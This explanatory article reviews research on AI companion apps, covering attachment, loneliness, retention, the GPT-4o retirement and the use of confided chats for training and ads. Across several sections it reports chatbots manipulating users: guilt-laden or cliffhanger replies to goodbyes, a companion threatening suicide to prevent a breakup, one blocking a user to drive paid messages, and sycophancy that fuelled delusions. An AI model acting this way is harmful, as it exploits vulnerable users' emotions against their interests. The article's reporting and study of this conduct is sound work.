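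The difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller than this effect, because the researchers compared the warm versions with a model they had deliberately made cold. In separate tests, turning the dial from −1.5 to 1.5 also raised the model's rate of sycophancy from 37% to 89%, so some of the attachment may have come from being agreed with.

### Fading appeal

In the first conversation, people found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had come to enjoy the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Week-long tests such as Meta's would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warmer personality later.

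Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and fell at 1, possibly because the model became too intense for something people knew was a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already not far from the setting where these responses peaked.

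While the warm AI became less enjoyable, separation distress rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a daily task that paid £12 an hour. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own scores changed over the month:

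| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Wanted it more while liking it less | 23.0% |

The 23% best fit the worry about dependence, but they include people who talked to the cold AI. The researchers estimated that warmth produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it, or about four in 100, so most of the 23% would presumably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. Compared with a cold AI discussing politics, a warm AI discussing emotional topics, as is usual on a companion app, produced one extra case for every 11 people.

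The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the AI's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 7.50 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who discussed politics, and they relied on the AI more. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this desire a month later, so repeated conversations seem necessary to create it.

Kirk and colleagues found less clear results when they looked at behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, but the warm and cold groups did not differ on average. Just over 91% of those who started the trial completed it, with no difference between versions. Completion is a weak test of retention because participants were paid to continue, but the trial offers no direct evidence that a warmer AI keeps people longer.

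### What access to past chats added

The trial also tested whether people become more attached to a model that tailors its replies to what they have disclosed. Half the participants used a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and their emotions. The other half used a model that started afresh every day.

When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, people with the remembering version gave it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the other version. Yet memory did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null. The exceptions were that people with the remembering version saw it as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

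One reason may be that warmth makes a chatbot seem to remember. Among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with a warm version thought it had remembered more, by 13 points. If a chatbot can seem to know someone without data about them, a company gains less from storing what users confide than the loop of disclosure and attachment implies. The result is consistent with Cox and colleagues' finding that people didn't write more to a chatbot that promised to remember them.

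The trial isn't decisive, because four weeks of short chats gave the AI little shared history to draw on, and its summaries may have been clumsier than the memory in a commercial app. Some users also complain bitterly when companions forget, so forgetting may drive people away even if remembering doesn't attract them. The trial's participants had less reason to leave over forgetting because they were paid to come back.

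### Relief from loneliness

Users have a straightforward reason to keep AI companions if the companions make them feel better. The clearest evidence that they do comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and Uguralp, *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026). Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. The reduction depended especially on whether people felt heard. People also underestimated how much the companion had helped, whereas one would expect them to overestimate it if companions worked mainly by making false promises.

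Schoenberger's article quotes Hermann, a marketing professor who was not among the study's authors, calling this rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". That the relief is momentary helps explain why longer studies have found less. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood rose slightly right after conversations with the warm AI, by 2.5 points more than with the cold one. But this effect faded over the month, and warm and cold AI had the same effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) and nearly the same effect on social health (0.04). People who had spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

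Observational studies point to possible harm over longer periods, though they are weaker evidence of cause. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarises a two-year study led by Aalto University, which found that AI companions may comfort people at first but draw them away from human relationships later. Folk and Dunn studied how turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness, and how loneliness predicts later turning to AI. They urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In a trial with ChatGPT, the heaviest users also reported more loneliness and dependence. Fang, one of the researchers, says in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that heavy use could be causing these problems or resulting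 from them.

These loneliness studies measured how people felt but not whether they returned. Short-lived relief would fit the engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which companies profit when lonely people keep coming back, but someone who feels better after a week might be just as likely to cancel as to subscribe.

### Replika against word games

One experiment tested whether people would keep using a companion chatbot once they were no longer paid to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked who was still chatting or playing. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games.

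*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that the daily puzzle games in its comparison were more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companions are unusually hard to give up. It also shows that a product without intimacy can bring people back, here by offering a new puzzle every day.

The experiment wasn't a fair test of a deep bond, though. The researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which removes much of what makes a companion intimate. The people they assigned to Replika might never have chosen it, and those who download a companion app because they want one may behave quite differently. Only 65 people from each group answered the follow-up.

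Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness or social health compared with the games. Participants who said at the start that they wanted someone to talk to tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier participants did not (0.03). This fits the Chinese survey, where loneliness was only weakly linked to the bond. It suggests that a company looking for users who will become attached should focus more on how much people want company than on how lonely they are.

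### What company records add

Companies hold the data that could settle the question, and some of it becomes public when they sell shares. In late 2025, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published user and revenue figures in a draft document for its Hong Kong stock listing. The figures cover Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, where people chat with AI characters.

In the first nine months of 2025, the two apps gained 51 million new users, but an average of only 20.1 million people used them each month. That was slightly fewer than in the last three months of 2024, when the monthly average must have been about 21.6 million, given averages of 14.7 million for the whole year and 12.4 million for its first nine months.

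Roughly as many people must therefore have left as arrived, or about 5.7 million a month, which is 28% of the monthly audience. If everyone were equally likely to leave, the average user would stay for about three and a half months (1 ÷ 0.28). In practice, many people probably try the apps for a day or two while a smaller group stays much longer. The calculation is also rough because MiniMax counts devices and accounts, so it may count a person with a new phone as a new user.

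About 1.39 million people paid for something on the apps during those nine months, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. But they spent an average of only $5.44 each, down from $7.42 and less than the price of one month of Character.AI's subscription. The low average shows that getting users to pay is different from keeping them as customers, but it doesn't prove that they cancelled quickly, because many may have subscribed late in the period or bought something once.

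These companion apps earned $11.2 million from advertising, or 60% of their revenue, compared with $6.6 million from subscriptions and about $1 million from top-ups.

These totals can't show whether attached users stay longer, because they combine people who have talked to one character every night for a year with people who tried the app once. The apps could lose most newcomers and still depend on a small group of devoted users.

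### Intentions, attachment and renewals

The evidence that closeness makes users stay is strongest for their intentions. Users who feel close to an AI companion say they will stay and pay, and Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that a warmer AI raises people's expectation of seeking AI companionship in future. This expectation applies to AI companions in general, and Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that it could benefit a competitor.

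There is also good experimental evidence that an AI's behaviour can cause attachment. The average effect over four weeks was modest. It came mainly from how the AI behaved and what people discussed, with little sign that stored data about users added much.

The evidence that closeness makes users stay is much weaker for actual continued use. Character.AI users who relied heavily on chatbots were more likely to stay, but neither seeking companionship nor being comfortable with disclosure separately predicted staying. In the one experiment that followed participants after their payments stopped, continued use was lower for Replika than for word games. The changes Chai tested did raise retention, but mostly by avoiding replies that users rejected.

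A company could directly test whether closeness makes users stay by randomly assigning new subscribers a warmer or cooler version of the same companion and comparing how many still pay after six months. It would need to keep the two versions equally competent and equally ready to disagree, and to report results separately for the small group of users who confide most.

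## What makes it hard to leave

Someone may keep a companion app for years because they like it better than anything else on offer, or because leaving would cost them too much. A company's retention figures look the same either way. Economists use the term switching cost for whatever a customer would lose, or have to do over again, by changing supplier. A user gains from moving only if:

value of the rival − value of the current service > switching cost

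Suppose a user values her AI companion at $10 a month and a rival at $14, but would need $60 to make up for starting over with a new one (all invented numbers). Over a year the rival is worth $48 more to her, less than the $60, so she stays with the companion she likes less. This is lock-in, in which users stay with a service despite preferring another because they would lose too much by leaving. If she preferred her current companion, she would stay even if she lost nothing by leaving, and that would not be lock-in.

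Companion apps use the same tricks as other subscription services, but much of the difficulty of leaving them is emotional. Users can face it even when they end a chat for the evening.

### Saying goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot rather than just closing the app, particularly after a long conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research into how companion apps respond to these goodbyes.

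The researchers opened new conversations on six apps and, after the chatbot's fourth reply, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app. On the five companion apps, an average of 37.4% of responses used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, used no manipulative tactics, which brought the rate across all 1,200 responses down to 31%.

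Chai's low rate is surprising, because a reward model that counts a chat's last replies as failures should favour replies that resist a goodbye. Chai may have changed its training since 2023. The researchers also reached its chatbot through a developer interface, which may skip the step that picks the most engaging reply. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training for long conversations causes every clingy farewell. The audit can't show whether the companies intended these replies.

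To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could end the conversation with a button or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

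| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
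| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3% of manipulative replies in the audit, and the experiments left it out. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Early summaries of the research said that these farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, a figure that De Freitas' 2026 summary leaves out. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the hook and 0.23 after a plain goodbye, a ratio of nearly 16. The 14 appears to count only the increase, since 3.37 extra messages is between 14 and 15 times 0.23. The hook gained only about three more messages and 82 more seconds, but either ratio sounds dramatic, mainly because people who got a plain goodbye hardly ever wrote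 again.

Participants also rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, and the researchers tested which of these could account for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five tactics but not for the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick, angry reply and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not account for any of the extra engagement. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who had chatted for 15 minutes rated their enjoyment about the same after a hook (57) as after a plain goodbye (58), but they rated their curiosity higher after the hook (68 versus 52). The researchers estimated that the extra curiosity accounted for only about six more seconds and a quarter of a message, so most of the hook's effect remains unexplained. People reported these feelings afterwards, so the explanation is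 less certain than the effect.

Many people who kept chatting were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after one of the tactics. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, sometimes reassuring Jessie or offering to talk later.

The follow-up also found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The most effective tactic therefore works with almost no intimacy. It works like a cliffhanger in a television episode, and a company that sells attention could use it just as well.

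The hook also caused no detectable backlash, whereas restraint and neglect raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a Tech Policy Press podcast (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That is slightly too strong, because participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. According to De Freitas' summary, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they sense manipulative intent.

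For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Participants readily spotted sexual role-play and false claims of authority, but often took flattery and politeness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it as manipulative, because they found it comforting or entertaining.

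The backlash figures come from people who had nothing to lose by quitting a fictional app. Someone who has had an AI companion for two years might forgive it for saying "I need you", or even like it. Guilt might also have a stronger effect on that person than on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes.

### Ending the relationship

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were dating an AI companion or had dated one. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Some had used companion apps, and others had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Six of the 16 relationships had ended.

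One woman's Character.AI boyfriend insulted her and told her what not to wear. When she tried to break up with him, he begged her to stay and threatened suicide. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again for the study several years later, her companion told her it had missed her.

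Some companions raised the subject of leaving before the user did. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

One woman's AI boyfriend, on the app BIMOBIMO, would block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. This case links an emotional demand to revenue more directly than any other in the study.

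Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. They conclude that developers design companions to hold on to users. Their interviews are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but weaker evidence of how developers designed them. Another user had taken the Character.AI boyfriend from a book, where the character had a mental illness, so the threat may have been role-play that went badly wrong. One man who wanted to give up Kindroid went back without any pressure, because its animated characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

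The study doesn't count how many participants tried to leave or how often companions resisted. The researchers found some of the 16 participants through their online posts about their AI relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share. The one suicide threat in this group is therefore weak evidence of how common such threats are.

Chen and Hiniker want companions to accept a break-up gracefully. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too heavily on companions, also recommends clear ways to delete memories, start over or leave without guilt. Companies could adopt most of these measures without making the companion worse for people who want to stay.

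### Taking the history along

A user who leaves also gives up whatever the companion has stored about her. After a year of talking about her family and work, she would have to start again with a rival that has none of that information. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2016 argument by Engels that people who can't take their data with them are locked in by what they have already put into a platform. They also lose bargaining power when the company raises prices or changes the service.

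A companion's memory of a user makes it more useful to her, which is a good reason to stay. It also makes leaving harder, but only because rival companions don't have it. If she could export those memories to a rival, her current companion would be just as good and she would be freer to leave. A company that cared only about quality would therefore have little reason to stop users from exporting them.

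A chatbot's memories are easy to export in principle, because they are mostly text that a different model can also read. Someone leaving ChatGPT can download past conversations, or ask it to list what it remembers and paste the list into another assistant. But they can't take the model that wrote the replies or the software that chose which memories to bring up. Users leaving a companion app may also lose the character's voice, appearance and the instructions that define its personality.

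In July 2026, at least two large chat platforms in China withdrew the humanlike characters that users had created, on the same day that new rules on such services took effect. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people about what they did next. Users could take screenshots of their chats, or select records by hand and import them into a separate app. A graduate student who had talked to her companion for two years could not move any records, because someone else had created the character and made it public.

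Other users tried to export chats of more than a million Chinese characters and load them into programs on their own computers. Some refused to move anything because they believed a companion with the same data and memories would still not be the same one. A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant was among those who chose to say goodbye, but her last message to her companion, asking him to wait until she got home, did not go through.

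The facts a chatbot has stored about a user may be fairly easy to replace. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats hardly changed how much people liked an AI, and Hwang and colleagues found that a new chatbot began to seem like people's own companion within three weeks. A user can retell the main facts of her life in an evening or two, but she can't pass on the old chatbot's way of talking like this. OpenAI's users discovered how much they valued that way of talking when the company replaced the model but left them their accounts.

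### When the company ends it

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is the best-known case of a company changing a companion against users' wishes. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users grieved the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. The following month, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February and had a relationship to lose, but not for newer users.

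GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users without warning, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

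Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user wrote of their companion Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cites a Japanese user who reported crying all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model.

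The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered too. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could have shaped these figures.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and 22,879 contained a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons.

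| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Few posts gave shared history as a reason, perhaps because users still had it. They missed GPT-4o's manner and the relationship they felt they had with it. If stored history were the main reason people stayed, changing the model while keeping the history should have caused much less grief. But the sorting of posts is only moderately reliable. Wu has so far checked only the reasons assigned to posts, comparing them with a human reader's on 200 posts.

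OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. It said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use.

The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only paying subscribers had got GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT and one user in 20 subscribes, it would be 2% of subscribers. Those users also had to pick the model deliberately, and some of their emotional conversations went to other models even after they did. Still, a company can't keep every old model running indefinitely for a small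 minority, and GPT-4o had flattered users and fuelled some of their delusions.

OpenAI had pointed users to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as warmer replacements for GPT-4o, but those who moved to GPT-5.1 soon lost that model too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company retired it on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

Giving a companion back can also make a later ending harder. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined discussions in online communities of companion users. People who blamed the platform for a change and thought it could be reversed got stuck in long attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves and knew it was final found it easier to move on. GPT-4o's users had seen OpenAI restore the model once, so they had good reason to think protest might work again. In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI retired the model, some were still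 campaigning.

### Loyalty to a character or to a company

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lai found few accounts of people moving to another service and many demands that OpenAI reverse its decision. In Wu's data, only 2.3% of the posts with enough text to interpret were mainly about alternatives. At first glance, this looks like strong loyalty to OpenAI.

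But both studies collected posts from a protest. Someone who cancelled ChatGPT in August 2025 and moved to Claude had little reason to post under #keep4o for the next seven months. So the 2.3% doesn't measure how many people left. OpenAI could find out by comparing cancellations among heavy GPT-4o users with those among similar subscribers who preferred other models, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

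The posts also don't express much affection for OpenAI. The most common theme in Wu's data was the company's response to the controversy and whether users could trust it. Users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that included a demand, and to restore or keep GPT-4o in 42%. They were angry with the company but loyal to the model, and any who stayed did so because no other company could supply it.

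Some users have tried to keep GPT-4o by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, just before the model was retired from ChatGPT. OpenAI continued to sell developers access to GPT-4o, but Wu notes that four days after the retirement it withdrew the version that matched the later ChatGPT model, leaving one from November 2024 as the most recent. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date developers will lose access too.

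Others want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal that one campaigner posted in October. The campaigner asks only for the finished model, not the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, any company could offer GPT-4o, and users' attachment to it would no longer tie them to ChatGPT.

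Users' attachment can also make it hard for a company to withdraw a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that building a model for emotional attunement can lead users to fight its removal. If OpenAI had found a serious flaw in GPT-4o, the users most attached to it might have been the last to accept a replacement.

Users sometimes protest a model's retirement for reasons other than intimacy. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6, users again called the change painful, and some thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). People often dislike losing a tool they have learned to work with, and Lai found this kind of dependence in the GPT-4o posts as well.

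Whether users can move a companion to another service depends partly on what they believe it is. The researcher Jaime Banks found that when the Soulmate app shut down, some users thought of their companion as a personality they could recreate and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others felt that it belonged to the app and had died with it. Lai argues that GPT-4o's users mostly saw their companion as part of OpenAI's platform, so moving it made no sense to them. A company that wants to keep attached users therefore gains from tying a companion's identity to a model that only it can run, but users then blame the company when it switches that model off.

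## What companies do with what users confide

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot, "I can't sleep since the divorce". She has stated the facts that she is divorced and sleeps badly. The company may also infer that she is lonely, about 40 or likely to need a new flat, and these guesses may be wrong. What happens to the facts and the guesses depends on who runs the chatbot, where she lives and often whether she pays.

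### Storage and safety checks

A user's message goes to the company's servers, where the model usually runs. The company normally keeps the message with her account so that she can reopen the conversation. If she deletes the chat, OpenAI usually erases it within 30 days, although a court can order a company to keep deleted conversations.

Software also checks messages for signs of danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, it passes the conversation to human reviewers, who can alert the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure, so it is unclear whether referrals are rising. The figure amounts to about one referral for every six million weekly ChatGPT users. The software has to examine many millions of messages, including ones about insomnia,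 to find the few that warrant a referral. Some people may tell only the chatbot what they are planning, which is a good argument for automated checks on private conversations but doesn't justify using those conversations for anything else.

Staff may also see messages for more ordinary reasons. Google has told users of Gemini, its general-purpose assistant, that human reviewers look at some chats to improve the service, and that it can keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. At a very small company, the developer may read what people write, as Noé Campo does at Seewa AI.

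### Memory and model training

A chatbot with a memory feature might save "recently divorced, sleeps badly" so that the user doesn't have to explain it again. ChatGPT can also use the same memory to help select advertisements.

Companies also use chats to train their models. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Anthropic joined the others in 2025, when it began asking Claude's users whether it could train on their conversations, with the switch already set to yes. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days.

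Users can usually opt out of having their chats used for training, but not everywhere. Character.AI's owner told a court in October 2026 that users in the UK and the EU can opt out, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The owner did not say this about Americans. Meta's engineers say the company trains its social characters partly on conversations with real users.

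Deleting a chat after a model has been trained on it doesn't undo the training, because the message has already slightly changed the model's internal numbers. Many people fear that a model will repeat their secrets to a stranger. The risk exists, since researchers have extracted memorised passages from language models, but a sentence like "I can't sleep since the divorce" doesn't identify anyone, because thousands of people must have written it. A long account with names, dates and a street address would be more dangerous.

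### How much a model can infer

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, what times of day the person uses it and what general topics they discuss. OpenAI uses this prediction to keep ads away from minors. It also keeps ads out of conversations that show loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Even this protective rule requires the company to infer users' emotional states.

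Such inferences are less accurate for personality than people might expect. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz had people chat with a bot built on GPT-4, which then estimated their scores on the five traits that psychologists most often measure. They compared its estimates with the results of a questionnaire. A correlation r between the two can be turned into a rough success rate. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model correctly places someone above or below average with this probability:

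P(correct) = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| What the chatbot was told to do | Average correlation | Share of variation explained | Correctly placed above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw out information about personality | 0.44 | 20% | 65% |
| Converse more naturally | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

The model was wrong about a given trait for roughly 35 people in 100 when it asked probing questions and 43 when it chatted more naturally, compared with 50 for guessing. Companies may now do considerably better, because newer models are more capable and an AI companion with a year of conversations has far more information about a user.

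Models are much better at inferring plain facts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. People had labelled the profiles by hand to provide the correct answers, so a careful human reader could also infer these facts from the comments, but the model could do it cheaply for everyone.

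Health is harder to infer from what people write. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) used an older kind of model on the posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, the model ranked the diagnosed patient as more likely to be depressed about 69% of the time.

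Even a more accurate model would be wrong about most of the people it flagged if the condition were uncommon. In an invented example, 5% of an app's 10,000 users are depressed, and a model detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 400 people who are depressed and 950 who aren't, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. A doctor couldn't rely on those flags, but an advertiser selling a sleep app might still profit from them, because depressed people are about six times as common in the flagged group as among all users.

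### Meta's advertisements outside the chat

When a user confides in Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the message can affect what they see elsewhere on Meta's platforms. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise posts, reels and ads. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta argues that people already expect their activity to shape their feeds, and that using chats will make those feeds more relevant.

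Meta promised not to show people ads based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list closely resembles the sensitive categories in European data-protection law. It fits intimate conversation poorly because it omits divorce, grief and loneliness, though insomnia probably counts as health. Meta made no matching promise about the posts and reels it recommends.

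Meta also didn't explain how it would recognise an excluded topic, as *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points out. The women in that study had asked AI tools about sexual and reproductive health, and they feared seeing ads based on what they had typed. Their fear is understandable, but it isn't evidence that Meta or anyone else has used those chats to target ads.

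At launch the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December. MacRumors (2025) reported that people elsewhere could keep Meta from using their AI chats for targeting only if they stopped using the AI. Meta points to its ad preferences, which let people adjust the ads they see. WhatsApp users have somewhat more protection, because Meta doesn't carry their AI chats over to its other apps unless they have linked their accounts.

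People can also appear in this data without using Meta AI. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Meta's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell the AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. For example, someone might paste in a text from their sister and ask how to cheer her up.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) worried that this gives Meta a stronger reason to keep people chatting, as advertising generally does. It is unknown whether Meta has changed its assistant as a result.

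### Advertisements in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

The ads mostly appear below a reply, with a label. OpenAI says they run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. The software selects an ad using the current conversation, the advertiser's bid and targeting choices, and the text of the ad. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and memory. Users who turn personalisation off still get ads matched to the current conversation. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

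OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, not chats, names or memories. But if a firm aims an ad at conversations about living alone after a separation, it can guess that the people who click have been discussing this.

OpenAI's rules on sensitive subjects have changed considerably since the launch:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's stated rule |
|---|---|
| February | No ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics |
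| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default; sensitive conversations still blocked |
| July and August | Approved health and finance advertisers allowed in more clearly defined categories; licensed legal services allowed in the US |
| November | More detailed list of the conversations in which ads may not appear |

Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the loosened ad restrictions, gave general questions about exercise or diet as examples of acceptable places for ads.

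The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), the most relevant to emotional closeness, bars ads from conversations that show a real person's grief, loneliness or relationship distress; significant mental health distress; or an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that displaces human support. On a plain reading, a user who writes "I can't sleep since the divorce" should see no ads in that conversation.

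But OpenAI also considers whether the sensitive matter is central, and "a passing reference alone" does not necessarily block ads. If the woman asks the next day which mattress to buy and mentions that she has slept badly since the divorce, she may well see an ad. The exception is reasonable because a stricter rule would block many harmless ads, but it makes the protection depend on how she words the question. The policy covers where ads appear, but neither it nor the help page explains whether a memory saved during a blocked conversation can influence which ad she sees in a later one.

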